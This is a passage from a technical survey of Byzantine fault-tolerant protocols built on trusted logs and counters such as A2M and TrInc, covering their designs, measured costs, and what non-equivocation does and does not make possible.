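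A2M-PBFT-EA can't rely on this, because the shared replica may be faulty. In a group of three with quorums of two, suppose A and B commit a request, B executes it, and B then becomes unreachable. The new leader, C, has only its own records and a report from A, which is faulty. If A leaves the request out of its report, C may give the same position to a different request. The rule of one message per slot doesn't prevent this, because A has never voted twice. Zhang and colleagues had to solve the same problem in their protocol, because a malicious host controls all input to and output from its trusted component and can discard messages.

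A2M-PBFT-EA therefore prevents a replica from leaving out a vote unnoticed. A replica that suspects the leader broadcasts a request for a new one, along with a fresh nonce. Each replica that collects a quorum of these requests hashes their nonces into one shared nonce. At least one of the nonces comes from a correct replica, so an attestation that includes the shared nonce can't have been prepared in advance.

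The replica then abandons the old view by advancing its commit log to the last slot of that view, so it can't cast another commit vote under the old leader. In its report, it lists the requests it knows about and attaches an attested lookup of the next slot after them. The lookup must show that a single jump to the end of the view skipped that slot.

Suppose, with simplified numbers, that the old view covers slots 300 to 399. A cast a commit vote in slot 317 but wants to hide it by reporting nothing after slot 316. To do that, A needs an attestation that a jump to slot 399 skipped slot 317, and the component can't produce one because slot 317 is full. A might instead have jumped from slot 316 to slot 319 and voted there. Slot 317 would then count as skipped, but the attestation would also show that the jump landed at slot 319 instead of 399, which reveals the later vote.

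So A must either report the vote or send no valid report, in which case C waits until it hears from B. If A reports the vote, C must propose the same request again for the same position. Chun and colleagues proved that this rule preserves a committed request through any number of leader changes. Their proof requires all the reports in a quorum to start from the same old view, so a replica that has fallen behind must first obtain proof of the changes it missed. If the change of leader takes too long, the replicas move on to the next leader.

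*Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* attributes the lower number of replicas to A2M-PBFT-EA "utilizing the same flow as PBFT". The flow is the same in the ordinary voting phases, but replacing a leader takes this additional round of messages and a much more complicated report.

### One untrusted server with a single history

A2M also helps when there is only one server, with no replicas to outvote it. SUNDR could guarantee only fork consistency, because its server could hide one user's changes from another. A2M-Storage gives users linearizability, which means that operations appear to take effect one at a time in a single order, and if one operation finishes before another begins, it comes first in that order.

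The server keeps two A2M logs, one for write requests and one for digests of the file system after each write. To write, a client computes the new state and sends it with the request, a nonce, and the latest version the client knows. If that version is current, the server stores the change, appends an entry to each log, and returns end attestations with the client's nonce. If another client has written in the meantime, the server returns the newer version and the client tries again. To read, a client sends a nonce and receives the content, fresh end attestations for both logs, and a proof that the content belongs to the latest state.

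Suppose A changes a file and disconnects, and B then asks to read it. A accepted the write as complete only after seeing it in the logs, so any end attestation with B's new nonce must include that write. The server can refuse to answer B, but it can't present the old file as current. Clients also store less, since a single recent version replaces SUNDR's list of every user's version number.

A service with one server cannot guarantee liveness, because it stops when that server does. A client that writes constantly can also force other clients to keep retrying.

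### The measured cost

Chun and colleagues tested both PBFT variants on a replicated file server. They used 1.8 GHz Pentium 4 machines on a 100-megabit network, four for A2M-PBFT-E and three for A2M-PBFT-EA, so each group could tolerate one fault. The client copied, unpacked, configured and compiled a small text editor and then cleaned up, which took about 14,500 file operations. These are the average times over ten runs:

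| File server | Seconds | Compared with PBFT |
|---|---|---|
| One server without replication | 23.7 | 16% less |
| PBFT | 28.4 | |
| A2M-PBFT-E with MACs | 28.9 | 1.8% more |
| A2M-PBFT-EA with MACs | 29.5 | 4.1% more |
| A2M-PBFT-E with signatures | 41.8 | 47.5% more |
| A2M-PBFT-EA with signatures | 61.9 | 118.4% more |

With MACs, A2M-PBFT-EA took about 4% longer than PBFT and 24% longer than the unreplicated server. Most of the 24% comes from replication itself, since PBFT took 19.5% longer than the unreplicated server. Signatures added much more time, because creating one took 256 microseconds and checking one took 194.

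The 4% figure comes from a favourable case. The A2M code ran as a library in the same memory as the program it was meant to constrain, so nothing isolated it. To simulate the time isolation would add, Chun and colleagues delayed each A2M call by 1 microsecond, slightly more than a system call took on their machines. They also hadn't implemented leader replacement for A2M-PBFT-EA, so the test covers only normal operation. Castro and Liskov had left it out of their first PBFT prototype too.

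A more distant component would slow the system because each call would take longer. With a delay of 10 microseconds per call, typical of communication between separate programs, A2M-PBFT-EA took 31.3 seconds. With a delay of 1 millisecond, typical of a call to another machine on the same local network, it took 192.5 seconds. Combining several operations into one call reduced this to 101.6 seconds, more than three times the original figure. A2M-PBFT-E makes fewer calls and took 65.8 seconds under the same conditions. A remote A2M service would therefore suit applications that change slowly, such as backups, better than a busy file server.

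In *TNIC* (2025), Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues rebuilt A2M with newer hardware and measured its basic operations on a log of 100 million entries. Each append took 1.26 microseconds in an unprotected version and 2.6 microseconds in a version that kept the entire log inside Intel's SGX, which isolates a program in protected memory. But lookups in the SGX version were 66 times slower than in the unprotected one, because the log filled more than 9 gigabytes and SGX offered only 94 megabytes of protected memory.

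The other two versions left the log in ordinary memory and protected only the code that numbers and authenticates entries. Appending took 32.4 microseconds with an isolated virtual machine on an AMD processor and 6.3 microseconds with a programmable network card, although the researchers simulated the card's delays. Lookups were as fast as in the unprotected version, but the lookup times cover only the host reading its own log and exclude the time a reader would need to verify an entry.

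## How little can the trusted part do and still work?

Levin and colleagues showed in 2009 that the trusted part only has to number and authenticate the log's entries, which is why Giantsidi and colleagues could leave A2M's log in ordinary memory. Levin and colleagues worried that designers would hesitate to use a trusted log, because it needs storage and complex code inside a small device that may sit in a hostile machine. Their alternative, TrInc (short for "trusted incrementer"), is little more than a secret key and a monotonic counter, which can only increase.

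### What the device holds

TrInc runs on a trinket, a device that a user attaches to a computer. The trinket never inspects the computer, so it needs only a channel for input and output, such as an ordinary USB connection, and it works even if the computer controls that channel.

The manufacturer gives each trinket a key pair, an identity *I* (normally the hash of the public key) and a certificate that the keys belong to a genuine trinket. A trinket can hold several counters, each with an identity *i*, a current value *c* that starts at 0, and optionally a secret key *K* shared with other trinkets. If a counter has no shared key, the trinket signs with its own private key.

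A dishonest host might try to delete a counter and create a new one with the same identity, which would start again from 0. A meta-counter, *M*, prevents this. The trinket raises *M* by one whenever it creates a counter and uses the new value of *M* as that counter's identity. If *M* is 5 and the host deletes counter 3, the next counter will be number 6, and no later counter will be number 3. The host can't delete or reset *M*. A trinket is useless once *M* reaches its maximum, so Levin and colleagues made it 64 bits long.

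As with A2M's logs, readers have to know which counter to expect, or a host could use two counters to make conflicting statements to different readers. People who share a computer also share its trinket, so they can use each other's counters or exhaust the trinket's resources. Levin and colleagues rely on the operating system to isolate these users, since neither problem lets anyone equivocate to a remote reader.

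### The Attest call, line by line

To bind a message to a counter value, the host calls Attest with the counter's identity *i*, the requested new value *c*′ and a digest *h* of the message. The trinket then does the following:

1. It checks that counter *i* exists.
2. It looks up the counter's current value *c* and key *K*.
3. It checks that *c* ≤ *c*′, and stops if not.
4. It authenticates the statement (*I*, *i*, *c*, *c*′, *h*) with *K*, or with its private key if the counter has no shared key.
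5. It puts this attestation in a short queue and drops the oldest one there.
6. It sets the counter to *c*′.
7. It returns the attestation.

The attestation contains both the old value and the new one. It covers every value above the old one, up to and including the new one, which mathematicians write as the interval (*c*, *c*′]. Suppose A's counter stands at 6 and A makes these requests in order:

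| Request | Counter before | Attestation | Values covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind "payment 1" to 7 | 6 | From 6 to 7 | 7 |
| Bind "payment 2" to 7 | 7 | From 7 to 7 | None |
| Bind "payment 2" to 6 | 7 | None | None |
| Bind "payment 2" to 8 | 7 | From 7 to 8 | 8 |

The trinket answers the second request, but its attestation says "from 7 to 7", which shows that the counter didn't move, so readers must not accept it as binding a message. If attestations left out the old value, the first two attestations would both say "7", and A would have two different messages for one slot.

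A could also have jumped from 6 to 8. The attestation for that jump would cover both 7 and 8, so A could never bind anything to 7, and anyone who asked about slot 7 would get proof that A had skipped it.

Each interval starts where the previous one ended, so no two can overlap. Levin and colleagues list four ways this could fail. The design prevents two of them, because line 3 keeps the counter from going down and the meta-counter keeps two counters from having the same identity. The other two are that someone breaks the cryptography or that two trinkets have the same identity. The design assumes the cryptography is strong and relies on an honest manufacturer to make each trinket unique.

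Not every monotonic counter has a check like the one in line 3. Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, tested 32-bit monotonic counters in flash memory chips from three manufacturers. All of them returned to 0 when incremented past their maximum of 4,294,967,295. Reaching the maximum took four to six weeks of constant increments. The specification for these counters doesn't define what should happen at the maximum. A TrInc host can use up a counter by asking for its highest value, but it can't return the counter to a lower one.

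### When the power fails

The host must store its own attestations. If the power fails after the trinket raises the counter to 8 but before the host saves the attestation, A can't show what it bound to slot 8. Readers may then suspect that A is hiding a message it has shown to someone else. The queue in line 5 lets the host retrieve recent attestations after a restart. Levin and colleagues suggest keeping about ten, but one is enough if the host saves each attestation to disk before requesting the next.

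The trinket itself may lose power between lines 5 and 6. The queue would then contain an attestation for 8 while the counter was still at 7, so A could retrieve that attestation and request another for the same value. To prevent this, the trinket checks its queue at every start and deletes any attestation for a value above the current count. The host can't already have a copy, because the trinket returns the attestation in line 7, after the counter has moved.

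### Reporting the count without changing it

The second request in the table also has an honest use. To check whether A is hiding recent messages, B sends A a nonce, and A calls Attest with the current counter value, 7, and the nonce in place of a message digest. Levin and colleagues call the result a status attestation, as opposed to an advance attestation, which raises the counter and binds a message.

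As in A2M's end operation, the nonce rules out an old attestation. B can then demand advance attestations covering every value from 1 to 7. Once B has them, it has seen everything A had bound to that counter when B sent the nonce.

### Sharing a key without losing proof

Signatures are slow, so a group can use one shared key instead. An administrator whom all members trust creates the key and encrypts it separately for each trinket. The trinkets never reveal the key to their hosts. When B receives an attestation from A, B uses its own trinket to check whether the attestation is valid.

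Unlike an ordinary MAC, such an attestation also proves to other members who sent the message, because each trinket includes its own identity in the attestations it makes. B's trinket holds the same key as A's but can't make an attestation in A's name. If B forwards A's message, C can check it with C's own trinket, so the group has transferable authentication without signatures. If the administrator leaks the key, anyone who has it can forge attestations from any member.

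### Rebuilding the trusted log

To show that a counter can replace a trusted log, Levin and colleagues rebuilt A2M with two counters per log. The high counter marks the last filled slot, and the low counter marks where the surviving entries begin. The entries stay in the host's untrusted storage.

| A2M operation | What the host does with TrInc |
|---|---|
| Append | Raises the high counter by one, binds the entry's digest to it, and stores the entry with the attestation |
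| Advance | Does the same, but jumps to a later slot |
| Look up a filled slot | Returns the stored entry and its attestation |
| Look up a skipped slot | Returns the entry whose attestation covers the jump |
| Look up a slot not yet reached | Gets a status attestation for the high counter, with "too early" and the reader's nonce |
| Look up a deleted slot | Gets a status attestation for the low counter, with "forgotten" and the nonce |
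| End | Returns the last entry and a status attestation for the high counter, with the nonce |
| Truncate | Deletes old entries and raises the low counter |

The host can lose or destroy an entry, but it can't replace one, because the attestation for that slot contains the original entry's digest. The host can look up a filled slot without calling the trinket. The log can grow as large as the host's disk allows, whereas an A2M component has to delete entries when its trusted memory fills up.

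The rebuilt log lacks A2M's running digest of all earlier entries. A host that needs this digest can compute it and include it in each new entry, where readers can check it.

Ben-David and Nayak (2021), in *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication*, reduced the interface further to study its theoretical power, leaving out the parts that only make TrInc more practical. The host submits a sequence number and a message. If the number is higher than any the trinket has used before, the trinket returns an attestation of the previous number, the new number and the message. Otherwise it returns nothing. A second function checks attestations. Since TrInc can do everything A2M does, any limit they prove for the counter also applies to the log.

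### Why a counter is close to the minimum

Suppose a protocol needs eight attestations from a module with only two bits of memory. Two bits allow four states, so by the pigeonhole principle, the module must be in the same state for at least two of the eight requests.

Suppose the module is in the same state when it receives its third and seventh requests. At the seventh, it has no record of having handled the third, so it will accept a different message in place of the third one, and the host will have two conflicting attestations. The module could avoid this by stopping before any state recurs, but then the protocol would stop too.

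A module that issues *n* attestations therefore needs at least *n* different states, which takes log₂(*n*) bits of memory. That is three bits for eight attestations and 20 for a million, the same as a counter that numbers them. The attestations must also be unforgeable, because otherwise the host could produce two conflicting ones without using the module.

This argument sets a minimum for memory. TrInc uses more than that for its keys, queue and meta-counter, so Levin and colleagues call it nearly minimal. They call the version described above "silver", and also proposed a cheaper "bronze" version without shared keys and a "gold" version with faster permanent memory, such as battery-backed memory.

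### A peer that hides a piece without reusing a number

A trinket guarantees that each counter value has only one message, but it can't interpret the messages. Levin and colleagues ran into this limit when they applied TrInc to BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users' computers, called peers, download a file in pieces from one another. Each peer tells its neighbours which pieces it has, and they trade with it only if it has pieces they lack.

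This gives peers a reason to hide pieces. Suppose a peer has pieces *p* and *q*, and two neighbours want both. If it reveals both, one neighbour may take *p* and the other *q*, and they can then trade with each other. If it reveals only *p*, both take *p* and have to come back for *q*. A peer that hides pieces downloads faster, but the system as a whole performs worse.

Hiding a piece is a form of equivocation. The peer acknowledged *q* to whoever sent it, and now it tells others that it doesn't have *q*. An obvious remedy is to let the counter stand for the number of pieces received and to have each peer attest to that number along with a list of its pieces. But a peer called Mallory can cheat this design:

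| Mallory receives | Counter | List she attests to | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece *a* from Alice | 1 | *a* | Alice |
| Piece *b* from Bob and piece *c* from Charlie | 2 | *b*, *c* | Bob and Charlie |

Alice, Bob and Charlie each see a list of the right length that includes the piece they sent. Mallory has only one attestation for each counter value. Yet she has three pieces, and Bob and Charlie don't know about *a*.

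In the corrected design, each attestation also names the most recently received piece. Bob now expects an attestation that names *b*, and Charlie expects one that names *c*. A single attestation can't satisfy both, so Mallory has to raise the counter to 3, and her list then needs three pieces. She could still leave out *a* by listing a piece she doesn't have, but a neighbour might ask her for it.

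Peers enforce the rule themselves. After sending a neighbour a piece, a peer sends it nothing more until the neighbour attests to having that piece. Peers also regularly ask one another for status attestations with new nonces, so a neighbour can't pass off an old list as current. A newcomer can still take one piece from each peer and give nothing back, because peers send the first piece before they can expect anything in return.

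Levin and colleagues concluded that designers must ensure that uniqueness at the counter also prevents equivocation about what they want to protect. Electronic money, another use they suggest, has the same difficulty. If the counter only numbers payments, a dishonest payer can promise the same digital banknote to Bob at counter value 7 and to Charlie at counter value 8. Both attestations are valid and unique, but the payer has spent the note twice. Preventing this would require rules that tie each note to a single counter value or make payees check all earlier payments.

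The test of the corrected BitTorrent design used simulated trinkets and ran on a local cluster with 23 downloading peers and one seeder, a peer that already has the whole file. One peer hid pieces, and the others stopped trading with it when they found out. In a representative run, the hiding peer's download took 27% longer than the average for the other peers and 33% longer than the median. Hiding pieces is therefore a losing strategy, at least when only one peer tries it.

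The penalty would have been much larger if the seeder had also cut off the cheating peer. That peer got 73% of its pieces from the seeder, while the others got an average of 11% of theirs that way. Levin and colleagues kept the seeder lenient to protect honest peers with damaged disks, because a peer that attests to a piece and then loses it looks the same as one that is hiding it.

### The cost on a smartcard

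Levin and colleagues ran TrInc on a commercially available smartcard, connected to a PC through a USB reader. These are average times over 1,000 runs:

| Smartcard operation | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Empty call | 6 |
| Advance attestation with the private key | 230 |
| Status attestation with the private key | 198 |
| Advance attestation with a shared key | 129 |
| Status attestation with a shared key | 106 |
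| Checking an attestation with a shared key | 86 |

Each attestation took the card 129 milliseconds, so it could produce fewer than eight per second. Using a shared key instead of a private key helped less than expected. It was over 500 times faster on the PC but less than twice as fast on the card. Levin and colleagues attributed the slowness to the intended use of such hardware, which normally performs a few operations while a computer starts up. TrInc may need it several times per message.

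They also put A2M itself on the same card to compare it with their rebuilt version:

| Operation | TrInc version (ms) | A2M on the card (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Append | 188 | 552 |
| Advance | 188 | 288 |
| Look up a filled slot | 0.01 | 304 |
| Look up a slot not yet reached | 162 | 290 |
| Look up a deleted slot | 162 | 351 |
| End | 162 | 294 |
| Truncate | 188 | 29 |

The TrInc version appends faster because it writes less to the card's slow memory. Looking up a filled slot takes almost no time because the host only reads its own storage, but other lookups still need a status attestation from the card. The TrInc version truncates more slowly because it needs an attestation immediately, whereas A2M waits until someone asks for a deleted entry. Levin and colleagues expected most of these differences to shrink as trusted hardware improved.

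### Less traffic for PeerReview

With TrInc, PeerReview's witnesses no longer have to exchange signed digests, because a node can have only one log per counter. Each node logs every message with an attestation, and the receiver ignores any message that arrives without one. To audit a node, a witness sends it a nonce and the number of the last entry the witness checked. The node returns a status attestation and all the entries after that one, and the witness replays them as before.

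PeerReview's extra traffic then grows linearly with the number of witnesses per node instead of quadratically. Levin and colleagues used traffic data from the original PeerReview study to calculate the savings for one to five witnesses.

The witnesses still have to replay the log, which takes time even on fast hardware. When Giantsidi and colleagues built a version of PeerReview with simulated delays for their network card, a single witness that audited after every message accounted for about a quarter of the total delay.

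### Faster counters since 2009

Attestations have become thousands of times faster. In *CheapBFT*, Kapitza, Behl and colleagues (2012) built a trusted counter on an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits. It authenticated a message digest in 57 microseconds, or more than 17,500 messages per second. The network card that Giantsidi and colleagues designed took 23 microseconds, 16 of them spent moving data between the host and the card. Its trusted part has 2,114 lines of code, and they used an automated prover to show that a model of its protocols prevents equivocation.

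Counters inside Intel's SGX are about as fast. *uBFT* (2022) reports that each access to such a counter takes 7 to 12.5 microseconds. The sender and the receiver must each access one, so a message protected from equivocation takes at least about 16 microseconds.

An enclave counter like this one is held in memory, however, and a counter that has to survive a restart is usually much slower. Kapitza and colleagues reported in 2012 that trusted platform modules (TPMs), the security chips in PCs, allowed only one increment every 3.5 seconds, to keep the counter's memory from wearing out. *CRISP* (2024) lists about 25 milliseconds for a TPM increment and 80 to 250 milliseconds for SGX's own permanent counters, while *Chimera* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives about 97 milliseconds for a TPM. Wear is still a problem, as *CRISP* gives a limit of 1.05 million increments for the SGX counters,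 which they would reach in about 12 days at one per second.

The counters in the flash chips that Werling and colleagues tested are a partial exception. They keep their value without power, and the manufacturers specify 45 to 80 microseconds per increment. In the overflow tests, the average time per increment works out to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 milliseconds, including communication and failed attempts. The chips can return the current count together with a nonce from the reader, much like a status attestation. But they don't bind a message to each value, so a designer would have to add that part of TrInc.

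## What does non-equivocation make possible, and what does it leave impossible?

The papers on A2M and TrInc attribute the reduction from 3*f* + 1 to 2*f* + 1 replicas to non-equivocation. Clement and colleagues showed in 2012 that the reduction also depends on the signatures both devices use.

### One message per key

Their definition uses a test, valid*ₚ*(*k*, *m*), where *p* is the sender, *m* is a message and *k* is a number that plays the role of a slot. Clement and colleagues call *k* a key, but it isn't a secret. The test is true if *k* validates *m* and *p* generated the pair. Non-equivocation then means:

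valid*ₚ*(*k*, *m*) ∧ valid*ₚ*(*k*, *m*′) ⇒ *m* = *m*′

In words, if two messages from *p* both pass the check for the same key, they are the same message. The formula doesn't require *m* to be true or *p* to send *m* to everyone. It also doesn't guarantee that C can check a pair forwarded by B, because that requires transferable authentication.

Clement and colleagues tested these two properties on reliable broadcast, in which one sender has a message for the whole group. A correct sender always delivers its own message, meaning it accepts the message as final. If any correct machine delivers a message, all correct machines eventually deliver the same one. Reliable broadcast is easier than consensus, replication or verifiable secret sharing, so those problems need at least as many machines.

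### Four runs that defeat non-equivocation alone

Suppose a protocol achieves reliable broadcast with only 3*f* machines on an asynchronous network. Faulty machines can't equivocate, but there is no transferable authentication. The proof splits the machines into three groups of *f*. With *f* = 1, the groups are single machines A, B and C, and A is the sender. Clement and colleagues construct four runs:

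| Run | Faulty machine | A broadcasts | Delays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C crashes at the start | *m*′ | None between A and B | A and B deliver *m*′ |
| 2 | A crashes after B has delivered | *m*′ | B and C hear each other late, A and C never do | B delivers *m*′, and later so does C |
| 3 | None | *m*′ | B and C hear each other late, A and C even later | B delivers *m*′, and later so does C |
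| 4 | B | *m* | The same as in run 3 | A delivers *m*, but C delivers *m*′ |

In run 1, C has crashed and will never answer, so A and B have to finish without it. Run 2 looks the same as run 1 to B until B has delivered *m*′, so B delivers it in run 2 too. C must then also deliver *m*′, although it has heard only from B. In run 3, C again hears only from B before it decides. It can't tell that A is alive, so it delivers *m*′ as before.

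In run 4, A broadcasts *m*, but B sends C exactly the messages it sent in run 3. C can't distinguish this run from run 3, so it delivers *m*′. A is correct and delivers its own message, *m*. Two correct machines have then delivered different messages, so the assumed protocol can't exist.

B doesn't equivocate in run 4. It gives one false account of what A broadcast, and it could give A the same account. A would recognise it as false, but A's messages to C haven't arrived yet. A trusted counter in B ensures only that B gives a single account, which can still be false. A's own counter doesn't help either, because C can't check what B claims to have received from A without transferable authentication.

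Signatures without non-equivocation fail for a different reason, as three runs show. In the first, B has crashed, and A and C deliver *m*. In the second, C has crashed, and A and B deliver *m*′. In the third, A is faulty and behaves toward C as in the first run and toward B as in the second, and messages between B and C are delayed. C therefore delivers *m* and B delivers *m*′ before either can see that A signed both.

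With both properties, neither attack works. If A has used key *k* for *m*, no valid pair (*k*, *m*′) exists, so B can't show one to C and A can't send one to anybody. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi describe a version of Tendermint that combines A2M with signatures in this way and runs with 2*f* + 1 machines.

### Turning crash tolerance into Byzantine tolerance

Clement and colleagues also gave a general method for converting a protocol that tolerates *f* crashes into one that tolerates *f* Byzantine faults, with the same number of machines and messages. Earlier general translations, such as Bracha's and Coan's in the 1980s, needed more machines. *Asynchronous Byzantine Consensus with 2f+1 Processes* (Correia, Veronese and Lung, 2010) had already described a conversion for consensus protocols that uses trusted components.

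A crash-tolerant program relies on every message it receives being one that a correct program could have sent. The translation restores that assumption by making each sender prove it. Every message carries:

- its number *k* and its content *m*
- all the messages the sender has received so far, with their signatures
- all the messages the sender has sent so far
- the sender's signature on the whole package

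The receiver checks the signatures and the numbering, then starts a fresh copy of the sender's program. It feeds in the messages the sender received and compares the outputs with the messages the sender claims to have sent. It applies the same checks to each enclosed message, and to the messages enclosed in those, back to the start. It passes *m* to its own program only after these checks succeed.

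Replaying the inputs catches a machine that announces an approval it never received. But a faulty machine could still run the program correctly twice, with different inputs, and send the outputs of each run to different receivers. Every message would pass the replay. An earlier translation by Ho, Dolev and van Renesse required each sender's messages to arrive in order, which doesn't prevent this, because each receiver sees the messages of a single run in order. The numbered keys prevent it by ensuring that any two receivers see the same history from a sender, except that one may have seen further into it.

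This method makes messages grow quickly. Suppose two machines take turns writing to each other and enclose every earlier message in full. The second message contains the first, the third contains the first and the second (which itself contains the first), and so on. Each message is twice as long as the one before, so the tenth holds 512 pieces of content and the twentieth holds 524,288. Storing repeated parts only once would remove the doubling, but each message would still need the whole history behind it. Clement and colleagues acknowledged that the method was impractical and suggested that receivers reuse earlier checks and that the group periodically agree on a checkpoint. *Recipe* (2025) starts from the same two requirements and uses modern cloud hardware to meet them efficiently enough for practical use.

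The translated protocol also has the same limits as the original. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus on an asynchronous network if even one machine may crash. Consensus protocols for such networks therefore rely on random choices or on some assumption about timing, even when the machines have trusted counters.

### Programs with secrets

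The translation can't protect secrets. To replay B's program, C needs B's starting state and every input B has received. If B holds a password, a private bid or a share of an encryption key, C learns the secret from the first message that depends on it.

Random choices also make it harder to check a machine by replaying its program. Clement and colleagues model each machine as an automaton whose next step follows from its state and the message it receives. If the program makes random choices, the sender has to reveal the results before anyone can replay it. A faulty sender can also choose the results it wants and report them as random, and the replay will still succeed.

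A translation for such programs must show that a message follows the rules without revealing the inputs behind it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement true without revealing anything else, can do this in principle, but they are far more complex than a counter and a signature. Giantsidi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the two properties always suffice to transform any crash-tolerant protocol. That claim holds for an ordinary replicated service whose replicas may all see the data, but it is too broad for a protocol that must keep its participants' inputs private.

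### Weak and strong agreement

The replay shows that the sender's messages follow from its inputs, but it also cannot check whether inputs from outside the group are valid. Clement and colleagues assume that they are. If a faulty machine misreports its own thermometer reading and then follows the program perfectly, its messages are indistinguishable from those of a correct machine with that reading.

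Whether this matters depends on which kind of agreement the group needs. Weak agreement requires all correct machines to decide on the same value. If they all start with the same value, they must choose it, but only if every machine in the group is correct. Strong agreement also requires the correct machines to decide on the same value, and if they all start with the same one, they must choose it whatever the faulty machines propose.

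Weak agreement is possible with 2*f* + 1 machines that have non-equivocation and signatures. Bhadauria and Choudhury (2018) proved in *Brief announcement* that strong agreement on an asynchronous network still needs at least 3*f* + 1 machines, even when all parties have transferable non-equivocation.

For example, suppose three sensors, at most one of them faulty, must agree whether to sound an alarm. A reads "yes", B reads "no", and nothing has arrived from C. A can't wait for C indefinitely, since C may have crashed. But C may instead be correct and slow, with a reading of "yes", while B is faulty. In that case both correct sensors read "yes", so A must decide "yes". By the same reasoning, B must decide "no", because A may be faulty and C may have read "no". If C has in fact crashed and A and B are both correct, then two correct sensors have reached different decisions.

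No machine in this example equivocates, forges a signature or breaks any rule of the protocol, so a trusted counter has nothing to prevent. Ben-David and Nayak note that the limit holds even if machines can only crash. A machine can take part normally before it crashes, and its reading then counts as one the others should have ignored.

If message delays have a known limit, A can wait until the deadline, and C's reading will have arrived if C is correct. With signatures, strong agreement then needs only 2*f* + 1 machines. The proofs above also let an adversary choose which messages are late. *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (2025) assumes that this is random instead, and achieves weak agreement with just *f* + 2 machines, although correct machines may disagree with a small probability.

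Replicated services can often manage with weak agreement. Their replicas have to order requests, and clients sign those requests, so a faulty replica can't invent one. Either order of two genuine requests is usually acceptable. Sensors, juries and price feeds are different because their inputs are the machines' own reports, and a faulty report shouldn't prevail over the correct ones.

### Computing on private inputs

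The distinction caused an error in work on secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result from their private inputs without revealing them. For example, they might find the highest of several sealed bids. This is possible on a synchronous network if fewer than half the parties are corrupt, but on an asynchronous network fewer than a third can be.

In *Asynchronous MPC with a Strict Honest Majority Using Non-equivocation* (2013), Backes, Bendun and colleagues set out to restore the limit of one half with trusted counters and signatures. An earlier asynchronous protocol with the same limit needed a synchronous broadcast round at the start and a form of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data. Their protocol needs neither, and it reduces the communication for each multiplication by a factor proportional to the number of parties.

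Before calculating, the parties must agree on whose inputs to use. They can't wait for all *n*, because up to *t* corrupt parties may never send anything, so they look for *n* − *t* parties that have provided an input. They run *n* agreement protocols in parallel, one for each party, to decide whether that party's input has arrived.

Bhadauria and Choudhury found that this step may never finish. With half the parties potentially corrupt, those agreement protocols can't guarantee strong agreement, so even if every honest party votes that an input has arrived, the group may still decide that it hasn't. The honest parties can then wait forever for a list of *n* − *t* inputs. This liveness failure comes from relying on strong agreement, which non-equivocation doesn't supply.

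### When two correct machines cannot hear each other

Ben-David and Nayak asked in 2021 whether all trusted devices that prevent equivocation are equally powerful. They compared trusted logs and counters with shared memory, in particular single-writer registers, where each machine has a register that only it can write to and all the others can read. Some data centres can provide such registers through network cards that let one machine access another's memory.

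The difference lies in a property called unidirectionality. A system has this property if it can organise communication into rounds so that, whenever two correct machines send each other a message in the same round, at least one of them receives the other's message before starting its own next round.

Single-writer registers make this easy. In each round, a machine first adds its message to its own register and then reads everyone else's. If B writes before C does, C will read B's message, because C reads only after writing.

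Counters can't provide the same guarantee if two or more machines may be faulty. Ben-David and Nayak proved this for sequenced reliable broadcast, which is at least as powerful as TrInc and therefore as A2M. This broadcast ensures that all correct machines eventually deliver the same numbered messages from each sender, in order. The proof divides the group into a majority of *n* − *f* machines, a single machine, and the remaining *f* − 1. With five machines and *f* = 2, the majority has three members, and the other two parts contain one machine each, D and E.

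If D has crashed and E's messages to the majority are slow, the majority receives nothing from either. It must still go on to the next round, because both could have crashed. E receives the majority's messages and must also go on, without a message from D. Likewise, if E has crashed and D's messages to the majority are slow, D must go on without a message from E.

Finally, suppose nobody is faulty, but everything that D and E send is slow. To the majority, this looks like either of the earlier cases. To D and E, it looks as if the other has crashed, so each starts the next round without the other's message, even though both are correct. The majority can't forward their messages, because it hasn't received any. A counter would prove that D's message is the only one for its slot, but not until the message arrives.

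Reliable broadcast is enough for unidirectionality, however, when at most one machine can be faulty (*f* = 1) and there are three or more machines. Each machine can then wait to hear from all but one member of the group, so a third machine hears from at least one of D and E and can forward that message to the other.

Conversely, unidirectional rounds and signatures can replace a trusted counter if the group has at least 2*f* + 1 machines. Suppose a faulty sender gives "payment 1" to B and "payment 2" to C. Each machine countersigns the copy it received and sends it to everyone in a unidirectional round. It issues a certificate only if it has *f* + 1 matching copies and has seen no conflicting one. The round guarantees that at least one of B and C receives the other's copy, so that machine notices the conflict and issues no certificate. Machines deliver a message only after collecting *f*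 + 1 certificates for it. At least one of those comes from a correct machine, and no two correct machines can issue certificates for different payments.

Shared memory is therefore strictly stronger than a trusted log or counter, and synchronous communication is stronger still. These are the minimum group sizes when signatures are available:

| System | Weak agreement | Strong agreement | Can two correct machines both miss each other? |
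|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous messages with trusted logs or counters | 2*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | Yes, if *f* > 1 |
| Single-writer shared memory | 2*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | No |
| Synchronous messages | *f* + 1 | 2*f* + 1 | No |

Shared memory's extra strength doesn't reduce the number of machines required in either agreement column. It matters for protocols that must detect a conflict before they proceed, and for anyone choosing which hardware to trust.

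### Silence as a second story

Under the formula valid*ₚ*(*k*, *m*), a sender can give its one message to B and nothing to C. Other researchers have used "non-equivocation" for a guarantee that excludes this. *On the Subject of Non-Equivocation* (Madsen and Debois, 2020) separates the two meanings. Under weak non-equivocation, all machines that receive a message from a given sender in a given step receive the same one, but the sender may leave some machines out. Under strong non-equivocation, the sender must reach everyone or no one. A2M and TrInc provide at best the weak form, because the host decides where to send what the device has signed. A channel that physically delivers each message to all listeners provides the strong form.

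The ambiguity had already made two claims seem to conflict. In 2012, Clement and colleagues proved that non-equivocation alone was not enough for agreement on asynchronous networks. In 2016, another group conjectured that a condition based on non-equivocation would be enough. Madsen and Debois pointed out that the proof concerned something like the weak form of non-equivocation, while the conjecture concerned something like the strong form.

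They worked out the minimums for each form on a synchronous network that never loses messages. The table compares these with the known minimums for unrestricted Byzantine faults and for signatures. In a broadcast, the group has to agree on what one member sent. In consensus, it has to choose one value from everybody's proposals, and if all the correct machines propose the same value, it must choose that one.

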